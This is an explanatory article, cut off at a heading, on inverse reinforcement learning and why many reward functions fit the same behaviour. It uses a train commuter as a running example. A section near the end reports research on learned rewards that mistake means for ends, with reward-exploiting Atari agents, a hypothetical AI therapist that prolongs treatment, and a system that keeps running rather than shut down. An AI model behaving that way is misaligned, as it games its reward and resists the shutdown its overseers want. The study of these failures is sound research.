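# Choosing Among Reward Functions That Explain Behaviour Equally Well

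## Reward functions and how they are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. IRL represents the agent's goals as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent can take, and models the agent as seeking a high total. Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng formalised it two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Driving is a common application. For instance, Arora and Doshi (2021) suggest using recorded car trajectories from freeway entry ramps to learn how a typical driver weighs safety and speed when merging.

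Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) still faces a problem that Ng and Russell noticed early on. Any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions, and no number of further demonstrations can narrow them down to one. Anyone using IRL therefore has to choose among them on grounds other than the behaviour.

### States, actions and returns

Suppose a commuter goes to her office by train. A *state* is the situation she is in: at home, at the interchange station in time for her connection, at the interchange but late, or at the office. An *action* is something she can do in a state. At home, she can take the direct train or a route with a change. *Transition probabilities* are the chances of reaching each next state after she acts. The direct train always gets her to the office, while the other route gets her to the interchange in time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2.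 From the interchange, she can take either of two equally fast trains to the office, so her choice there makes no difference.

Suppose she cares only about time, and her *reward function* takes off one point for every ten minutes. The direct train needs 40 minutes and scores −4. The first leg of the other route scores −1.5. The second leg scores −1.5 if she is in time and −4.5 if she is late and has to wait half an hour. A *discount rate*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later; with γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its face value. The *return* is the discounted total, here in the form that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use:

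$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $R$ is the reward for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ by taking $a_t$. The direct train has a return of −4. The route with a change has a return of −2.85 on a good morning and −5.55 on a bad one. Its average return is −3.39, which is 0.61 higher than the direct train's.

A *policy* is a rule for what she does in each state, with probabilities if her choices vary. The observer sees this policy or estimates it from enough mornings. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. At home, $Q^*$ is −4 for the direct train and −3.39 for the change.

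### Three planners, and how to run one backwards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term "planner" for a function that takes in a reward function and outputs a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Most technical papers call it a "behavioural model". Ordinary reinforcement learning runs a planner forwards, from a reward to a policy, and IRL runs it backwards. The researcher observes the policy $\pi$, assumes a planner $p$, and looks for a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. The inferred reward depends heavily on the assumed planner, and inferring a reward without assuming one is a separate problem. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms assume one of three planners.

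The first is the optimal planner, which Ng and Russell used. It picks only actions with the highest $Q^*$. An optimal commuter who cares only about time takes the route with a change every morning. If an observer who assumes this planner sees her on the direct train even once, the observer must conclude that the two routes are worth exactly the same to her, even if she was only tired that day.

The Boltzmann-rational planner leaves room for sleepy Tuesdays. Every action has some chance, and better actions are likelier:

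$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

The number β fixes how closely choice follows value. Near zero the commuter is tossing a coin, and as β grows she approaches the optimal planner. With β = 1 she takes the change on 65% of mornings, with β = 5 on 95%. (Papers differ on the notation, and some write 1/β where this formula has β.)

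Maximum causal entropy, the third planner, comes from Brian Ziebart's work. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a demonstrator who maximises return plus a bonus for randomising between actions:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, H(\pi(s_t))\Big)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices in a state, and α is the weight of the bonus. The policy that solves this looks like the Boltzmann one, with 1/α in the place of β, except that a "soft" version of $Q^*$ takes over from the original:

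$$Q_\alpha(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha} Q_\alpha(s',a')\right)\right]$$

The soft version also counts future bonuses. At the interchange the commuter can take either of two equally good trains, so she can choose at random and earn a bonus without losing any reward. With α = 1 she takes the route with the change on 77% of mornings, compared with 65% for the Boltzmann planner with the same reward and β = 1. An observer who assumes the wrong model will misjudge how much she minds a long journey.

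Skalse and Abate use the example of a train traveller to defend the bonus as a sensible model of a person. She can go direct or take a slightly faster route that becomes slow if she misses a connection. If her attention is limited, she may well prefer the direct train, because the other plan works only if she gets every step right. The bonus roughly captures this preference, since such a plan leaves little room to vary her actions without loss.

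The word "causal" means that the entropy of each action depends only on what the agent could know when she acted. Gleave and Toyer show that ordinary entropy, taken over the whole course of events, also counts the randomness of the world. The model would then give the commuter a bonus for not knowing whether she will make her connection, and would assign risky routes a higher probability for a reason unrelated to her.

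To use a maximum causal entropy algorithm, a researcher first picks features of a journey, such as minutes travelled and number of changes, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm guesses the weights, computes the policy that the planner would produce from them, and compares that policy's average feature totals with the commuter's. If she makes more changes than the policy does, the algorithm raises the weight on changes. It repeats this until the totals match. Many policies might match, and the algorithm takes the one with the highest causal entropy, which *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes as the least biased explanation of the data.

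So maximum entropy is already a selection rule of sorts, as well as a planner, but it selects a policy rather than a reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the reward stays undetermined under all three planners, even if the observer knows the policy exactly.

### The feasible set

In the commute example, an observer sees a commuter take the route with a change on 65% of mornings and assumes she is a Boltzmann planner with β = 1. He can deduce that this route is worth 0.61 points more to her than the direct train, but not why. She may want to save time, or she may be indifferent to time and value the coffee at the interchange at 0.61 points. Both reward functions give exactly the same policy.

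Two reward functions are *behaviourally equivalent* when they produce the same observed behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines $R_1$ and $R_2$ as equivalent when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, where $f$ is the process that turns a reward into data. Equivalence therefore depends on the planner and the environment. The time reward and the coffee reward are equivalent on this railway under all three planners. If the coffee is worth 2 points, they are still equivalent under the optimal planner, since the change is best under both rewards. They are no longer equivalent under the Boltzmann planner, because a commuter with the coffee reward would now take the change on 88% of mornings.

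The *feasible set* is the collection of all reward functions that fit the observed behaviour under a stated planner. For the optimal planner, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define it as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\pi} = \left\{ R \;:\; J_R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') \right\}$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. In words, it is every objective for which the person could not have done better. The set always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, since a person who wants nothing cannot go wrong.

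Lazzati and colleagues credit Alberto Maria Metelli and co-authors with proposing, in 2021, that an algorithm should report the whole feasible set of rewards rather than a single one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends this idea to data from several people, none of whom acts optimally. However, Lazzati and colleagues prove that without further assumptions no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently when the number of states is very large. They propose instead to score each reward's compatibility with the demonstrations by how close the demonstrator comes to the best possible return under that reward. Many rewards can share the top score, so the ambiguity remains.

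### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

When the reward is hard to identify, a system sometimes does better to imitate the policy without inferring the reasons behind it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. The algorithm uses the feature matching described above. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, then two policies with the same average feature totals earn the same return, whatever the weights are.

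Armstrong and Mindermann say that copying a person's behaviour is not enough when the system must work in a new environment, do better than the person, or be something people can interpret.

If the railway halved the direct journey to 20 minutes, a copy of the commuter's old policy would still take the route with a change on 65% of mornings. That would be a mistake if she cares about time. A system that had learned the time reward would switch to the direct train at once, but one that had learned the coffee reward would not. Lazzati and Metelli give the more industrial example of demonstrations collected in a simulator for a machine that will work in the real world. Transfer to new environments is the best reason for wanting the reward, but rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove, for the three standard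 planners, that this ambiguity does no harm while the learned reward stays in the environment it came from, but that safe transfer to another environment cannot be guaranteed.

A system that copies the commuter takes the slower route on 35% of mornings, as she does, while one that maximises the time reward never takes it. This improves on her behaviour only if those trips were mistakes. If she sometimes takes the slower, direct train because she wants to sit still and read, the system has removed something she values. Whether a deviation counts as an error or a preference depends on the planner the researcher chose.

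Biologists have used IRL to interpret animal behaviour, where the inferred reward is itself the result. Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred reward needs to be the true one if the purpose is to learn what somebody wants, but that its accuracy matters little when IRL is a tool for imitation, as long as the reward helps.

### The person's reward, and the reward a system should pursue

Which reward function is hers is a different question from which reward function a system should act on, but much writing on IRL moves from one to the other without comment.

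Even if everyone knew that the commuter changes trains for the coffee, that wouldn't settle whether a route planner should send her that way. She may be trying to give up coffee. The planner may also serve ten thousand other passengers, and the interchange may already be dangerously crowded. These considerations affect what the system should do without casting doubt on what her reward function is. Conversely, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can serve a person well using a reward function that was never hers.

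Armstrong and Mindermann compare inferring reward from behaviour with David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise. The comparison is helpful, but it treats the person's reward as an "ought", which seems one step too early. What she wants is plausibly a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't settle it, and what a machine should do given that fact is a separate question. Both steps need assumptions from outside the data. Those used to infer her reward can be inaccurate about her, but those used to decide what the machine should do can also be unfair or reckless, even when every belief about her is correct.

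A selection rule, which picks one reward function or policy from the equivalent candidates, may work well for one question and badly for the other. The oldest rule, from Ng and Russell, picks the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its rivals. Simplicity rules pick the candidate with the shortest or sparsest description, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how Ng and Russell added a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states. Averaging rules weight the candidates and choose the policy that does best on average across them. Worst-case rules choose the policy with the smallest shortfall under the least favourable candidate, where the shortfall is the return lost by not following the best policy for the true reward. A designer can also impose constraints that shrink the set of candidates, and Skalse and colleagues note that researchers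 have commonly done so until a single reward remains. Reflection rules let the person choose among the candidates after careful thought. Moral rules rank the candidates by whether they are good things to want.

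## Which reward functions behaviour cannot separate, and when the difference matters

The time reward and the coffee reward fit the commuter's behaviour equally well, as do infinitely many other reward functions. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them, for each common kind of data, by working out which changes to a reward function leave the data unchanged. Their results assume that the observer knows the planner and has unlimited data. The ambiguity they find is therefore a minimum, and an observer who doesn't know how the person makes decisions faces much more.

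### Four changes that can leave behaviour the same

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. An optimal planner still acts the same, but a Boltzmann-rational one does not. If the commuter's rewards double, she takes the route with the change on 77% of mornings instead of 65%. Doubling β would have the same effect, so an observer has to know β to learn how strong her preferences are.

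*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives every state $s$ a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for each step to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives a credit on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. The charge comes one step later than the credit, and the γ in front of the credit makes up for the delay, so the two cancel in the return. All that remains is the charge for leaving the state where the agent started:

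$$G_2 = G_1 - \Phi(s_0)$$

Leaving a state subtracts its potential from the reward, whichever action the agent takes. Every action in that state therefore loses the same amount of value, and the differences between actions don't change. The behaviour of all three standard planners depends only on those differences. A state where the process ends must have a potential of 0, because the agent never leaves it to have the potential subtracted again.

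*Redistribution over successor states* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same:

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R_2(s,a,s') - R_1(s,a,s')\big) = 0$$

Here τ(s,a) gives the transition probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$, and τ(s′ | s,a) is the probability of reaching $s'$. Suppose the commuter's reward rises by one point when she reaches the interchange late (probability 0.2) and falls by a quarter of a point when she is on time (0.8). Her average reward stays the same, so her behaviour doesn't change, even though she now minds lateness less. Rewards for transitions that can't happen in the environment can take any value without affecting behaviour.

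The widest class consists of *optimality-preserving transformations*. $R_2$ is such a transformation of $R_1$ if there is a function Ψ of the state for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

holds for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is one of the best under $R_1$. Ψ(s) is the value of state $s$ under the new reward. In effect, one can choose any values for the states, set the rewards of the best actions so that they reach those values, and let every other action fall short by a hair or by a million points. The best actions remain the best, and everything else about the reward can change. This class includes the other three.

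### What each kind of data leaves open

Besides policies, Skalse and colleagues study comparisons, in which a person chooses between two courses of events. These may be whole *trajectories*, which begin in a starting state and go on indefinitely, or finite *fragments* of them. In noiseless comparisons, the person never picks the worse option. In noisy comparisons, she sometimes does, but less often when the difference in return is large, following the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann planner. The table lists what they prove for each source when the planner or noise model is correct and β is known.

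| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that takes each of the best actions at least sometimes | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | Potential shaping and redistribution over successor states |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Any change to the reward for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to steps that the agent can never reach |
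| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and any change to impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps all rewards in the same order and zero at zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to unreachable steps |

Oddly, the noisy sources leave less open than the noiseless ones. An observer of an optimal commuter learns only that the route with the change is at least as good as the direct train. With a Boltzmann-rational commuter, he can also work out by how much, because her lapses become rarer as they become more expensive:

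$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \beta\left(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\right)$$

An observer can learn even more from noisy comparisons. If β is 1 and a person prefers a given step to nothing happening in 73% of trials, the reward for that step is 1. By repeating this for every possible step, the observer can recover the whole reward function. But few people have ever had to compare a single step with nothing happening, and Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a person errs equally often whether the stakes are high or low, her choices reveal only which option she prefers.

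The result for the optimal policy holds only if the commuter takes each of the best actions at least sometimes. Otherwise, an action she never takes might be just as good as the one she does take, and the reward that is zero everywhere would fit again. An observer who sees only an optimal commuter's journeys, rather than her full policy, also learns very little about places she never visits. If she never goes to the airport, he can conclude that it isn't attractive enough to draw her there, but he can infer almost nothing about the rewards for what she would do inside it.

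### When the ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity matters only if it changes the answer to some question that the observer wants to settle. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. As before, $f$ is the process that turns a reward function into data. Let $g$ be the calculation for which somebody wants the reward, such as finding the best policy for a robot. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

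for every pair of reward functions. In words, all the candidates that fit the data must give the same answer in the intended use.

If a reward function will be used to find an optimal policy in the environment that the data came from, policies from any of the three standard planners determine it well enough, and so do noisy comparisons.

Noiseless comparisons can fail the test when chance is involved. Suppose the café at the interchange sells a sandwich worth 1 point and a surprise dish, which is fish or mushrooms with equal probability. The commuter prefers fish to the sandwich, the sandwich to nothing, and nothing to mushrooms. If fish is worth 10 points and mushrooms −10, the surprise dish is worth 0 on average and she should have the sandwich. If fish is worth 100 points instead, the surprise dish is worth 45 on average and she should take the gamble. She would rank fish, the sandwich,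 nothing and mushrooms in the same order in both cases, so that ranking can't determine which she should choose.

If the purpose is to find out what the commuter wants, $g$ returns the reward function itself, so any ambiguity fails the test.

### How equivalent rewards come apart

The test's outcome also depends on where somebody uses the reward. On Saturdays the commuter can stay at home, which is worth 6 points, or walk to the lake. The first half of the walk, to a bridge, is worth 0 and the second half is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, walking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she walks.

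Shaping this reward with a potential of 5 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else makes the first half of the walk worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second half worth 10 − 5 = 5. The whole walk is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. Under the original *lake reward* she walks only for the lake, while under the shaped *stroll reward* she enjoys both halves. The two rewards are behaviourally equivalent under all three standard planners for this walk and discount rate.

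Suppose a designer then builds the learned reward into a system with γ = 0.5. Under the lake reward, walking is worth 5 and stopping 6, so she should stop. Under the stroll reward, walking is worth 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, so she should walk. At γ = 0.9, the 4.5-point credit at the bridge exactly offset the later charge. At γ = 0.5, the charge counts for only 2.5, which leaves a surplus of 2. The best choice differs between the two rewards for any γ between 0.3 and 0.6. A smaller change, such as from 0.9 to 0.8, would have left walking the best choice under both.

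A change in the odds can have the same effect. Suppose the commuter's observed choices at the café fit a surprise dish worth 0 to her. She may be indifferent to both fish and mushrooms, with rewards of 0 and 0, or she may love fish and hate mushrooms, with rewards of 10 and −10. These rewards are behaviourally equivalent under all three planners as long as the two dishes are equally likely. Then a good catch raises the chance of fish to 90%. The surprise dish is still worth 0 if she is indifferent, but 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 if she loves fish. A system that had learned the indifferent reward would keep ordering her sandwiches. The best order differs between the two rewards once the chance of fish exceeds 55%.

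Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities where the learner gets its data, and τ₂ those of the deployment environment, where somebody uses the learned reward. Take any true reward function $R_1$, and write down any number $L(s,a)$ you like for each state and action. Then there is a reward function $R_2$, a redistribution of $R_1$ under τ₁, for which

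$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau_2(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,s')\right] = L(s,a)$$

wherever τ₁ and τ₂ differ. A learner that can't detect redistribution may therefore end up with a reward that is wrong by any amount, in either direction, in every place where the odds have changed. This applies to observers of all three standard planners.

In the café example, the proof reduces to solving two equations. Fitting the old behaviour requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 0, where $x$ is the reward for fish and $y$ is the reward for mushrooms. Giving the dish an average value of $L$ in the new environment requires 0.9x + 0.1y = L. The solution is x = 1.25L and y = −1.25L for any $L$. When $L$ = 8, the rewards are the fish lover's 10 and −10. When $L$ = −100, they are −125 and 125, which describe someone who hates fish. Two different sets of odds always give two independent equations, so a solution always exists.

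The theorem shows that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but not that a learner is likely to choose one. The theorem also sets no limit on the size of the rewards. If the chance of fish rises only from 50% to 51%, the surprise dish can be worth 8 only if fish is worth 400 points and mushrooms −400. Ruling out such extreme tastes makes a learner safer against small changes than the theorem suggests, but it requires an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

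The result also requires that the reward can vary with the successor state $s'$. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute and the theorem no longer applies. Skalse and colleagues point out that a researcher who restricts rewards this way assumes that the person is indifferent to how the action turns out. At the café, this would mean that she gets the same reward from ordering the surprise dish whatever arrives.

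A more sensible model would treat the plate of fish and the plate of mushrooms as two separate states, each with its own reward for eating. The reward then depends only on states and actions, but the old ambiguity returns. Rewards of 0 and 0 for the two plates still produce the same orders as rewards of 10 and −10, but lead to different orders when the odds change. Restricting the reward this way removes redistribution but does not make transfer safe in general.

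### What a second person can reveal

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why some ambiguity survives. They assume a maximum causal entropy planner and a reward that depends on the state and action only. Given an observed policy π, choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. There is then exactly one reward function for which π is the policy and $v(s)$ is the value of being in each state:

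$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

The policy determines the first term but not the other two. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state. An action can be attractive because its immediate reward is high or because it leads to good states, and a single policy doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

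A second person can help to separate the two. Suppose the commuter has a neighbour with the same tastes but less patience, whose γ is 0.5. Let $w$ be the reward for the first half of the Saturday walk, $b$ the reward for the second half and $h$ the reward for stopping at home, and take α = 1. The commuter walks on 95% of Saturdays, so for her, walking is worth 3 points more than stopping:

$$w + 0.9\,b - h = 3$$

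The neighbour walks on only 27% of Saturdays, so for him it is worth 1 point less:

$$w + 0.5\,b - h = -1$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4b = 4, so the second half of the walk is worth 10 points and the first half is worth 6 points less than staying at home, which is the lake reward. If both had the stroll reward, the neighbour would have walked on 73% of Saturdays. Only a constant added to both $w$ and $h$ is still undetermined, and it does not affect anyone's choice on a Saturday.

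Cao and colleagues prove that observing two people with the same reward but different discount rates or environments is generally enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. The two decision problems must differ enough, which usually requires actions to vary in how they affect what happens next. In practice, the difference must also be large enough to outweigh errors in estimating behaviour. If the neighbour's γ were 0.89, the observer would be dividing by 0.01 instead of 0.4, so an error of 0.1 in one estimated gap would put the value of the lake out by 10 points.

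Observing one person with a deadline can sometimes replace observing two people. As the deadline approaches, the future counts for less, so her behaviour changes. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these changes reveal the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth to her.

The assumption that two people have exactly the same reward function is harder to justify. An observer would already have to know a lot about the commuter and her neighbour to know that they share all their tastes. It is usually easier to watch one person in several environments.

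### Choosing the environments

Sometimes the observer can choose those environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) imagine a psychologist who can rearrange the walls of a mouse's maze. They assume an optimal planner and rewards that depend only on states, and they divide the ambiguity into two parts.

*Representational unidentifiability* is the part of the ambiguity that no experiment can remove. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they give the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They prove that this happens exactly when one reward function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. They regard the difference as one of units, like dollars and cents. They also include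 the constant reward function in this category, because it makes every policy optimal and so fits whatever the mouse does.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best behaviour in their environments because those never end, but it can when an environment does end. If the commuter loses 5 points on every step of her Saturday, staying at home is worth 1. Walking takes two steps, so it is worth −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, and she now stays at home.

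*Experimental unidentifiability* is the ambiguity that remains because nobody has yet done the right experiment. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ has food, or perhaps another square $y$, which lies on a shortest path to $x$, has a little food too. A psychologist can move the walls to find out. If the mouse goes to $y$ whenever $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, then $y$ has food too, and the psychologist can use the distances to estimate roughly how much it is worth compared with $x$.

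Amin and Singh give a procedure that removes all experimental unidentifiability, to any desired precision, when the experimenter has complete control over the transitions. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament, in which the agent can either stay in one state or move to another. One experiment can compare many pairs. For every other state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $p$ and to the best state otherwise. Repeatedly halving the range of $p$ locates the value at which the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where $d$ is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

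Few experimenters can use any environment they like. When only certain environments are available, Amin and Singh propose repeatedly picking the one that is guaranteed to shrink the feasible set of reward functions the most. This needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

Amin and Singh's simulations show how poorly a selection rule can do with data from one environment. The agent lived in a ten-by-ten grid with one square worth 10 points, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Amin and Singh tried Ng and Russell's rule, including its penalty for non-zero rewards, in 100 random mazes with ten penalty strengths. Even the best combination of maze and penalty strength got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5 points on average.

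### Learning from corrections

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, move from experiments to a system that works for one person over many tasks. The person has a reward function that stays the same across tasks, which might include courtesy towards other drivers. Each task adds a reward already known to the system, such as points for parallel parking. The known rewards provide a unit of measurement, so the person's reward function is ambiguous only up to an added constant, not in scale.

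If the system can choose the tasks, it can again find the reward by repeated halving. For each state, it lets the person either stay there or move to a reference state worth 0, and adjusts the task reward until she switches. It can test every state at once, so the number of demonstrations depends on the desired precision but not on the number of states.

Usually the tasks come from elsewhere. The system then proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the shortfall is greater than some tolerance ε. The algorithm encloses all the remaining candidates in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and acts on the candidate at its centre, which is a selection rule in its own right. Every correction rules out the candidates on one side of a cut through the centre, and the algorithm draws a smaller ellipsoid around what remains. Amin and colleagues prove that the total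 number of mistakes can't exceed

$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of reward parameters. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. They also prove that in the worst case any algorithm must make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

This approach limits the number of mistakes but may not identify the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the system copies the first demonstration and learns nothing more, which does no harm until the task changes. New task rewards alone may not help, because the person's actions also have to affect the outcome. A passenger who can't steer reveals nothing about where she would like to go, whatever reward she is offered for arriving. Every mistake above the tolerance counts as one towards the limit, however large it is, so a system could stay well within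 the limit and still make a serious mistake before anyone corrected it.

### Means mistaken for ends

Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum entropy methods tacitly assume the person is short-sighted. In the formula above, this means giving every state the same value $v(s)$, so all of her preferences count as immediate reward. An observer who made this assumption about the Saturday walk would conclude that getting to the bridge is in itself 3 points better than staying at home. The learned reward still produces the right behaviour as long as it is used on the same walk, with the same planner and discount rate.

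The distinction between means and ends matters more when circumstances change. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

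Marklund and colleagues show that confusing means with ends can also do severe damage in the original environment. Their example has three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* −1 and the *terminal goal* a large number $M$. At each step, an agent trying to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε. There it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which leads straight back to the common state. The aim is to maximise average reward per step.

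With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it is 5 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal. Under the learned reward, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while always moving on earns an average of only 1.03. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

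The general result concerns a confused reward, which is a weighted mixture of the true reward and the value of each state, where value includes what the person expects to gain later. However small the share of value in the mixture, the best policy for the learned reward provably earns −1 once $M$ is large enough and ε is small enough. This happens because the agent can't visit the most rewarding state often but can visit a valuable, unrewarding state as often as it likes.

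This does not contradict the finding that ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, because that finding assumes that the observer has the right model of how people choose, and here the learner has the wrong one. A person comparing two fragments of behaviour is likely to consider where each one leaves her as well as the reward along the way. The common method of learning from comparisons, due to Paul Christiano and co-authors, assumes that she considers only the reward within each fragment. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method then learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. In their example with ε = 0.01, this produces the worst possible policy whenever $M$ exceeds about 1.01. With longer fragments, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

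Potential shaping also rewards the agent for reaching a useful intermediate state, but it penalises the agent for leaving, so the agent gains nothing by returning to that state repeatedly. The confused reward has no such penalty. Marklund and colleagues recall a simulated bicycle from 1998 that earned reward for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal, collecting the reward repeatedly without ever arriving.

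The best evidence that learned rewards can fail in this way comes from a 2018 study of Atari games by Borja Ibarz and co-authors. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a reward for being in a promising position. The study's evidence from *Private Eye* is less clear. The agent kept moving back and forth below a suspect's window, but it sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward also counted near misses as successes.

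Their other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist might have learned its reward from transcripts of treatment for obsessive compulsive disorder, in which patients practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist might get more reward by asking for one-minute exercises indefinitely. In another, people want a system to shut down, and its learned reward credits each step towards shutting down. The system might then keep running to take more of those steps.

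Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about slight confusion only for the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value. A provider could also correct the therapist as soon as somebody noticed the short exercises, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the system might then settle on another intermediate goal, which would need its own correction.

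## Inferring a reward when the person's way of deciding is unknown

Marklund and colleagues' learner mistakes means for ends because it has the wrong model of how people choose. Nobody has a complete model of how real people choose. Inferring the planner from behaviour along with the reward avoids the need for one, but makes the ambiguity much worse if the observer assumes nothing about the planner. Behaviour then rules out no reward functions, whereas it rules out most of them when the observer knows the planner.

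### Four explanations of a cigarette

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They warn that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still miss what the person values.

Suppose a man smokes one cigarette every evening after dinner, and let not smoking have a reward of 0. Armstrong and Mindermann would describe him by a planner–reward pair (p, R), which is compatible with his policy π if p(R) = π. At least four pairs are compatible with his policy.

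| Planner | Reward for a cigarette | What a system maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best action | 1 | Keep him supplied |
| Urge-driven: does what he craves, and takes the best action when he craves nothing | −1 | Help him stop |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst action | −1 | Help him stop |
| Indifferent: smokes after dinner whatever the reward | 0 | Nothing in particular |

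The urge-driven and anti-rational pairs both imply that he dislikes cigarettes, but they differ about the rest of his life. If he is anti-rational in everything, he also dislikes his dinner, his seat belt and his daughter's visits, and a system acting on that reward would stop all of them. Most people would immediately dismiss this explanation and the indifferent one, but they would be relying on what they already believe about people, because both pairs fit his behaviour perfectly.

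### Any reward fits any behaviour

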